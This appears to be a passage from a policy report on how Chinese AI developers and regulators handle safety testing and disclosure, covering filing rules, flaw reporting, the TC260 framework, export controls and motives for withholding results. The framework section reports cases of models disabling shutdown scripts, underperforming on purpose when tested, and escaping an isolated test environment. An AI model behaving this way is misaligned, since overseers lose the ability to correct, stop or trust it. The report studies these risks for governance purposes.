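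In its 2024 document, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, TC260 also calls on providers to pay close attention to more extreme dangers. These include long-term risks, such as models that can deceive people or copy themselves, and misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. However, TC260 attached no question set or pass mark to that passage, so a company could consider itself to be paying close attention without running any experiments.

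The frontier section of CAICT's voluntary benchmark tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China.

The regulator may also ask for more in private than the written rules require. Concordia AI reported in the headline of its 10 September 2026 newsletter that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks. If officials then asked DeepSeek or Alibaba for test results, the public list of filed services would not show it.

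### The 2021 rules on software flaws

Dangerous-capability evaluations in cybersecurity can uncover flaws in real software. Since 1 September 2021, China's Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products have required a company to report a flaw in its own product to the industry ministry within two days.

People who find a flaw generally can't publish the details until the maker has a fix. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they have to discuss it with the maker and go through the industry and public security ministries. The rules also ban releasing tools designed specifically for attacks. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker.

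Delaying publication until there is a fix is also common elsewhere, and it protects users. The two-day deadline for telling the government and the limits on telling foreigners are unusual.

The rules do not distinguish between flaws found by people and flaws found by AI models. This already matters for Z.ai, which opened a disclosure site in August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). The company said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

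Z.ai didn't make those products, so the two-day duty falls on any of their makers who are subject to the rules. The rules encourage Z.ai to tell the makers, and the exception covers foreign makers. Z.ai can also publish a total, as it did. It can't freely publish the details of an unfixed flaw, or send them to a foreign testing institute that wants to check whether the model really found it.

The effect on evaluation reports should therefore be modest. A developer can still write that its model found 30 previously unknown flaws in a test, but it may have to withhold the evidence until the flaws are fixed. If a product's maker never issues a fix, outsiders could wait a very long time for that evidence.

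The rules clearly cover ordinary bugs in the software that runs a model, such as one that lets a stranger read other users' chats. It is less clear that they cover jailbreaks, which exploit behaviour the model learned, so there may be no line of code to repair. Because a developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, a rule against publishing flaws before they are fixed could become a permanent ban.

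In practice, regulators don't seem to apply the rules that broadly. CAICT itself published the prompt that could make DeepSeek R1 reason endlessly, even though people could still have been running unfixed copies.

That could change if the government starts treating jailbreaks as software flaws. CAICT's planned database of AI vulnerabilities is a step in that direction. Dangerous capabilities would be harder to fit into the same system, because a model that is good at writing exploits is working as designed and its maker has no defect to report.

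### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026, a year after version 2.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 drafted it with research institutes, companies and the CAC's technical centre, under the CAC's guidance. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) said the Chinese government issued it, which makes it sound more like law than it is.

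Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is guidance, but that regulators can use it to assess the companies they supervise. Wen thought it could also help a company win users' trust. A developer therefore has some reason to follow it, although ignoring it isn't an offence in itself.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will improve itself at a speed and in a direction that people can't foresee or control. One of the framework's five governing principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times.

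Under model safety, TC260 lists models that acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating them, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A separate box gives three examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after an order to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better assessment.
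- In other cases, a model trying to raise its test score escaped its isolated environment and broke into real outside systems.

TC260 doesn't name the models or their developers, but it correctly concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in version 2.0. Version 3.0 puts more weight on agents and robots, which can turn a bad decision into an action.

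TC260's framework lists weaknesses of closed models as well as the familiar ones of open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders have difficulty auditing them. TC260 therefore treats secrecy about safeguards as a safety problem, at least for closed models.

Li Yangchun, whose institute helped write the framework, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that testers should adjust what they test as the technology changes, and combine scheduled evaluations with emergency ones. Li described a process in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks.

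This would improve on relying on a company's own report, because a third party can catch exaggerated scores. It would help less with evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves better when tested could do so for both the company and the third party.

Some of the routine testing also doesn't exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, told CCTV News that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and guardrail strength. The guardrail tests would help with misuse, but none of the three would directly show whether a model can assist with a biological weapon.

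More specific tests may come through standards for agents. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, published by Concordia AI in AI Safety in China, describes a TC260 report that proposed eight new standards, including some on agent security testing, and prioritised six of them for the following one to two years. The report focused on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but it also discussed limits on autonomy and human intervention.

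Neither Xinhua's announcement nor the CCTV interviews mention a duty to publish test results. The first version of the framework, in 2024, advised service providers to publicise what their products can and can't do. It also advised developers to write detailed test reports, but didn't advise them to publish these reports. Even if a later version does, publication will be voluntary until a regulator or a law requires it.

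### What a company has to report when something goes wrong

Incident reporting is strictest for harms that Chinese regulators already police. If a chatbot provider finds that its service has produced illegal content, the Interim Measures require it to stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities.

Separate national rules on cybersecurity incidents have been in force since 1 November 2025. Ordinary network operators must report a serious incident to the provincial CAC within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have less time. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people.

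An AI agent that escaped from a test and did that much damage would presumably fall under the cybersecurity rules, which cover harm to a system regardless of who or what caused it. But if the agent got out, copied nothing and stopped, the incident might not reach any reporting threshold, even though the company could have learned something very important about its model. The same goes for a model that rewrites its shutdown script in a laboratory.

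In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide to AI emergency response that lists types of incident and defines four levels of severity. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the guide mentions frontier risks only briefly, and the AI clause added to the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no new legal requirements. Companies in China could therefore use the guide's procedure for a loss-of-control incident, but they have no clear duty to report the early signs of one.

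These duties require a report to the authorities but don't give the public a right to read it, although an incident that affects many users will be hard to keep secret.

### The planned AI law

China still has no national law devoted to AI. On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, spoke at a press conference on the new five-year plan. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up work on "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. Three days later, the national legislature ended a session in which it adopted several laws. Xinhua's report on the session names no AI law among them, though the legislature approved an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

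An earlier change in the government's legislative plans looked like a retreat from a single AI law. Zhang Linghan, who led a group of experts drafting such a law, argued at the time that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. AI Safety in China reported that Zhang expected China to add AI provisions to other laws as they came up for revision. November's announcement suggests that a comprehensive law is back on the agenda, but China could still add provisions to other laws in the meantime.

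Scholars have published their own drafts, and one updated version added protection for whistleblowers and broadened ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China. Whistleblower protection could matter a lot, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company ran a worrying test. But the scholars' drafts have no legal force, and the government may not adopt the whistleblower provision.

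The most important choice for disclosure in the law will be who receives the results. Lawmakers could require dangerous-capability evaluations for the first time but have companies send the results only to a ministry. Officials would then know much more about the risks of Chinese models, but the public record might hardly change.

### Who receives what

The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

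| Information | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot self-assessment, test questions, keyword list and labelling rules | Provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | The service's entry in the list of completed filings |
| Officials' own tests of the chatbot | The CAC | Only that the service passed |
| App that uses an already filed model | Local internet regulator | That the app is registered |
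| Flaw in a company's own software | Industry ministry, within two days | Details after a fix, if someone publishes them |
| Flaw that a developer's AI model finds in another company's product | The product's maker; telling the ministry is voluntary | Totals at any time; details normally after a fix |
| Illegal chatbot output | The competent authorities | No automatic publication |
| Serious cybersecurity incident | Provincial CAC office, usually within four hours; other authorities for critical infrastructure | No automatic publication |
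| Deception or shutdown resistance in a laboratory test | No clear duty to report | Whatever the developer or tester chooses |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | No general duty to run or file one | Whatever the developer or tester chooses |

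## Why findings are withheld

Chinese developers have rarely explained why they publish so few safety results, so observers mostly have to infer their motives. But different motives would lead to different behavior, and the record fits some of them much better than others.

### No test was run

The LessWrong post *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, which predates the disclosures of late 2026, took the simplest view, that Chinese companies weren't testing new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them.

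If developers publish no results because they haven't run the tests, they should need time to produce results when asked, and outsiders should find faults that a simple test would have caught. Both have happened. DeepSeek published its safety tests of R1 eight months after the weights, once a journal's reviewers had asked about testing. CAISI needed only a common jailbreak to get past the safeguards of a later version. However, DeepSeek could have run a similar test, seen a similar result and released the model anyway.

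A standard economic model gives a rough idea of how many missing safety scores could be due to a lack of testing. Suppose that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that customers care about safety and assume any AI model without a published score is as safe as the average for such models. A company that has tested its AI model publishes the score if it is above that average.

If customers know that every company has tested, silence collapses. The best half publish, which lowers the average for the rest, so the best of those publish too, and so on. But if only some companies have tested, the ones with bad scores can pass for untested. Let *p* be the share that tested and *x* the score, as a fraction of 100, below which a tested company stays quiet. Then:

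*px*²/2 + (1 − *p*)*x* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

If half the companies tested, *x* is about 0.41, so a company with a score of 35 withholds it and one with a score of 50 publishes. The share of all models with a published score is *p*(1 − *x*), which equals the 3.6% that SemiAnalysis found when *p* is about 7%. In this model, about 93% of the releases were never tested.

That isn't a serious estimate, because the model assumes that customers care about safety scores and that publishing them has no downside. If customers ignore the scores, a company could test everything and publish nothing. But the calculation does show that private testing alone doesn't explain the missing results, since we would still need to explain why so many companies with decent results didn't want the credit.

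The most common reason for missing results from biological and loss-of-control tests before 2026 is probably that developers never ran the tests, though no outsider can confirm this. These tests are harder to run than a refusal test, and nobody required them. This can't explain every missing result, because public chatbots need a content safety test before launch, and Zhipu and Tencent have since published results for their flagship models.

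### No rule requires publication

If companies withhold findings mainly because no law requires them to publish, we would expect them to publish about as much as they are asked for. The record fits this quite well. Eighteen companies described their practices in general terms when CAICT asked signatories of the 2024 commitments about them, and DeepSeek supplied scores when reviewers asked about safety testing.

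The lack of a rule requiring publication doesn't explain the differences among Chinese developers very well, because it applies to all of them. The five start-ups published results for 6.3% of their releases, against 2.0% for the four large internet companies. Law also doesn't explain the difference between China and the United States very well, since OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, when no American law required one.

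Requiring developers to test their models wouldn't necessarily lead them to publish the results. China already requires content safety tests, and most of those results stay with the regulator and aren't published.

### Secrecy law

China's revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. The law already covered state secrets and intelligence, and the revision added other documents, data, materials and items related to "national security and interests", without defining that phrase. It targets people who steal, buy or illegally provide such material in dealings with foreign organisations or individuals. The law would more plausibly apply to unpublished results from hacking evaluations sent to a foreign testing institute than to a paper that anyone can read.

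The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets followed on 1 May 2024. State secrets, which can include matters of science and technology, are supposed to go through formal classification. The revision added a clause on "work secrets". These are matters that state bodies and other units produce or obtain in their work, which aren't state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The law left the details to separate rules.

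A researcher can check a document for a classification mark, but can't as easily predict whether someone will later decide that disclosing an embarrassing jailbreak rate had adverse effects. The work-secrets clause seems most relevant to an institute such as CAICT, which belongs to a ministry and may obtain results while doing the ministry's work. It seems to apply less clearly to a private company's own tests, unless the company ran them for the government. This is an inference from the clause's wording, not from a case about AI evaluations.

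The enforcement case that researchers are most likely to remember is that of Capvision, a consulting firm that put clients in touch with industry experts. State security officers raided the firm in May 2023, and state television accused it of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information. Someone invited to brief a foreign institute on a Chinese model's weaknesses could easily see a resemblance to their own situation, even though the case wasn't about AI safety.

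Secrecy law does not appear to be the main obstacle, because results that name domestic models became more common after 2023, and some came from state-backed researchers. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published an analysis of risks from Chinese and foreign models in July 2025. AI Frontiers reported that the analysis used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Researchers at state-owned China Unicom criticised DeepSeek by name. In November 2026, Concordia AI published cyber and biological findings about DeepSeek's flagship model in English.

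So the law doesn't work as a general ban. It may still prevent some publications, but a count of published papers wouldn't show the ones that researchers decided not to write. The published papers may also be the ones that were easier to publish. The Shanghai laboratory put every model it tested in July 2025 in a green or yellow zone. A state-backed report that put a named Chinese model in the red zone would reveal more about what officials tolerate. Confidential interviews with researchers would be better evidence still.

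Officials have also begun to treat the strongest models as security assets. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (July 2026) reported that the authorities had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher national-security penalties for stealing AI technology. This could make companies more careful about what they publish, but Z.ai released its evaluation note on GLM-5.3 only two months later.

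Secrecy law is a plausible reason for caution at ministry-linked institutes and in private exchanges with foreigners, but it doesn't explain well why a company wouldn't publish a model's refusal rate.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported that 23 of them are in AI and presented the change as a way to protect national security and keep core technologies in the country (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*).

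荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, went through the details. A large model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of these conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability ranks in the world's top ten

The draft also restricts AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, and prohibits the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI.

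Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks in the top ten but is exempt because its weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, isn't exempt because it is closed. Ordinary use of any model through an app or an API isn't covered.

The exemption gives people who build safety tests a reason to publish them. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has written software that measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities. Sending the unpublished software to a foreign partner may count as exporting a restricted technology, but software already in a public paper falls outside the controls. The draft could therefore favour publishing the software over sharing it privately with one trusted foreign institute, even when the material is hazardous.

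Developers can also have a reason to withhold capability results. A company that wants to install a closed model on a foreign customer's servers may not want to publish proof that the model ranks in the top ten. The incentive is clearer for AI agents, because some of the draft's conditions for them are test scores. According to 荣, one condition covers planning technology that can split a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the split and a 90% success rate on the parts. A developer whose agent has a 91% success rate would have some reason not to publish that result.

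Developers may also want to release weights before the rules become final. That would leave less time for safety tests and make a staged release like Zhipu's less attractive, since anything still unpublished could later need a licence.

These incentives are all inferences from a draft. Material that is already public may be exempt, but developers apparently go through officials before releasing a new model. On 22 October, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). It is unclear whether officials ask for safety results at that point. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the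 supply of models, although it wasn't doing so now.

The low rate of disclosure up to September 2026 predates the draft, so the draft can't explain it. Fangcun AI, Tencent and Concordia AI still published detailed reports in the six weeks after the draft appeared.

### Bad results can cost customers or invite restrictions

A company worried about its reputation would be likely to publish flattering figures promptly and unflattering ones late, anonymously or never. The results for Tencent's Hy4 roughly fit this pattern, as its improved hallucination rate came out 16 days before its frontier-risk test results. Z.ai publicised the number of software flaws its models had found, which also advertises their security skills. CAICT's anonymised results fit too, since CAICT depends on companies volunteering.

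Deciding whether to publish results on dangerous capabilities is harder, because a high hacking score can attract both security customers and foreign regulators. Chinese institutions have good reason to worry about the regulators. In March 2025, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts trade with organisations that Washington considers a security concern. AI Frontiers thought the listing would also discourage non-commercial contact, because the limits on technical exchanges about AI aren't entirely clear.

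There is no good evidence that a published safety test led to that listing or any other. The fear may still affect decisions, but it doesn't explain Zhipu's behavior very well. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and in September 2026 it published one of the few Chinese launch documents to cover cyber or biological capabilities. Perhaps it had less to lose because it was already on the list.

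Withholding findings also doesn't protect an open-weight developer for long, because anyone can test the model. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, writes that Anthropic published a report on GLM-5.3 in September describing weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as its own Claude Mythos. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the model's developer, so customers had reason to want a second source. A developer that has published detailed results of its own can answer such a report more convincingly than one that has published nothing.

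Developers will probably gain less from withholding unfavorable findings as rivals and independent groups test more Chinese models. DeepSeek may have reached that conclusion, since it took a commercial risk by paying for Concordia AI's assessment without a right to veto the findings.

The commercial explanation fits the record better than the others. Its main weakness is that there may have been no results to hide.

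### Hazardous detail should stay private

A good biological test contains questions that an attacker might find useful, and a good cyber test may contain working exploits. Careful developers in any country therefore have reason to withhold this material.

If preventing misuse were the usual motive for withholding findings, reports would give overall scores and methods but leave out the prompts. Concordia AI's public summary partly fits this pattern, since it reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro can help troubleshoot laboratory work without explaining how to get that help. But the summary also omits the number of shutdown cases, which would not help anyone build a weapon.

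The danger of publishing findings is an even worse explanation for the 813 releases with no disclosure. A company endangers nobody by publishing a toxicity score or a refusal rate, or by stating that it tested for biological misuse and found no serious uplift.

A better argument for withholding a model's name is that criminals could use it to choose the model that is easiest to jailbreak. This could justify CAICT's decision to anonymise the two coding models it found to be high-risk, at least until the developers have fixed them. After a few months, though, anonymity probably protects the developer more than the public, because attackers can try several open models in an afternoon, while a company that has built one of them into its product may never think to check it.

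### Do Chinese leaders doubt the risk?

If the people in charge don't believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, they won't spend much on testing for it. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) said that warnings of AI doom seem remote and Western to many people in China. It suggested that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible.

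In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals for slowing AI development as "fearmongering", and state media called them a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). But during a visit to Washington that month, Xi Jinping said that AI had to stay under human control.

A government can take loss of control seriously and still suspect that a rival's proposal to slow down is a trick. Other statements from that month would be hard to explain if the Chinese government simply didn't believe in the risk. The government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that resist shutdown and deceive testers. *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, by Hengesbaugh, discusses a magazine article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI.

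Frontier safety in Chinese policy is better described as a low priority than as a risk policymakers don't believe in. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that it came second to AI development and economic growth. That would explain small budgets for biological and loss-of-control tests, but not why developers also publish so little about privacy and toxicity, which Chinese regulators have cared about for years.

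Officials who are confident that they can shut a model down may have more reason to test how often it resists, because they plan to rely on shutdown. A data centre has a power switch that no model can rewrite, but copies of an open-weight model run on many people's computers, and an agent may be able to edit the software that is supposed to stop it.

### What changed in late 2026

Several possible causes of the turn to disclosure arrived within a few months.

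| 2026 | Possible pressures | Disclosures and safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| August | EU enforcement powers begin | Z.ai opens its site for disclosing software flaws |
| September | Governance Framework 3.0; Chen's article; Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's evaluation note and staged release |
| October | SemiAnalysis count; draft export controls; Fangcun AI's report | Moonshot's reduction in cyber capability |
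| November | Plan for a comprehensive AI law | Tencent's Hy4 system card; Concordia AI's report on DeepSeek |
| December | | DeepSeek's policy summary |

The order of events rules out a few connections. Tencent had to choose its training data before it launched Hy4 on 4 November, so the AI law announced on 3 November can't have prompted the cybersecurity filter. The SemiAnalysis count, published on 8 October, probably came too late to prompt the filter either, although it could have encouraged Tencent to write a fuller card. Similarly, Concordia AI must have started its 36 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro well before they appeared on 26 November.

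**EU duties.** The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the amount in China's draft export controls. Developers of such models must run evaluations, including adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Open-weight models aren't exempt from these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

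DeepSeek's documents seem to be written with these duties in mind. Both Concordia AI's assessment and DeepSeek's policy have "systemic risk" in their titles. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's policy covers almost the same four. The code also asks companies to use independent external evaluators in many cases, and to publish summaries of their risk frameworks where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluator and then published a policy summary.

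In 2026 the European AI Office selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. A firm that hopes to do outside evaluations for European purposes has good reason to write reports in a form European officials recognise.

This evidence is still circumstantial. DeepSeek used version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework and may have taken its list of risks from there or from the wider literature. The policy file was in Chinese, an odd choice if European officials were the main readers. The EU duties also fit the other companies less well. Press accounts of Tencent's card refer to "frontier risks", and reports to the EU's AI Office don't have to be published in full.

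Most foreign customers can't have insisted on safety results, because foreign use of Chinese models grew for years while the models came with almost none. Alibaba's Qwen models are popular abroad, yet SemiAnalysis found safety results for only 2.9% of the company's releases. Developers abroad increasingly use Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones, and a bank or a hospital may want to see a safety report before it builds on one. Agents may have changed what customers ask for, because a model that can edit files and send email can harm a customer in more ways. That would fit the timing, but no developer has given it as the reason.

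**Stock listings.** Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to 荣. A company preparing to sell shares has to describe its risks to investors, and a hacking scandal just before the sale would be very expensive. Moonshot's decision in October to limit its model's offensive cyber skills is consistent with this, but the broader record isn't. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had been listed for years, and by mid-September they had together published results for only nine of 420 releases (2.1%). DeepSeek isn't listed, and it has disclosed more than any of them about how it decides whether to release a model.

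China's state planning agency wants legislation covering the full life cycle of AI. Thorbecke quoted one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, as calling AI safety "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone". Companies that expect a law have reason to show that they can manage without strict rules, or to influence the rules by setting an example. The framework published on 14 September could have had a similar effect, since regulators can use it to assess companies.

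Chan (2026) argued in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers would need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. Chan compared it with climate change, which Chinese policymakers came to see as a serious problem in its own right after a turning point in the late 2000s. If AI safety follows the same path, disclosure should continue even when relations with Washington and Brussels are bad, but a few months of reports aren't enough to tell whether that is happening.

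**Stronger models.** Claude Mythos's hacking ability alarmed officials in Washington. In June 2026, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie predicted that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. By the end of September, Anthropic was describing GLM-5.3's hacking abilities as Mythos-class.

If this explanation is right, companies should have addressed cyber risks first, and on the whole they did. Tencent filtered its cybersecurity training data, Moonshot reduced its model's offensive cyber skills, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews. A developer might reasonably have skipped these measures for a model that could barely write a working exploit.

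Tang has also spoken publicly about a more distant danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Thorbecke reported that Tang thought it would need international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world". His statement suggests that at least some of the change comes from real concern, although he wasn't explaining why Z.ai published its test results.

DeepSeek is the main exception to the explanation based on stronger models. Concordia AI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro less dangerous than the leading models in all five areas, yet DeepSeek commissioned the broadest assessment and wrote the most detailed release policy. European rules seem to explain DeepSeek's case better, while growing cyber capability better explains those of Z.ai, Tencent and Moonshot.
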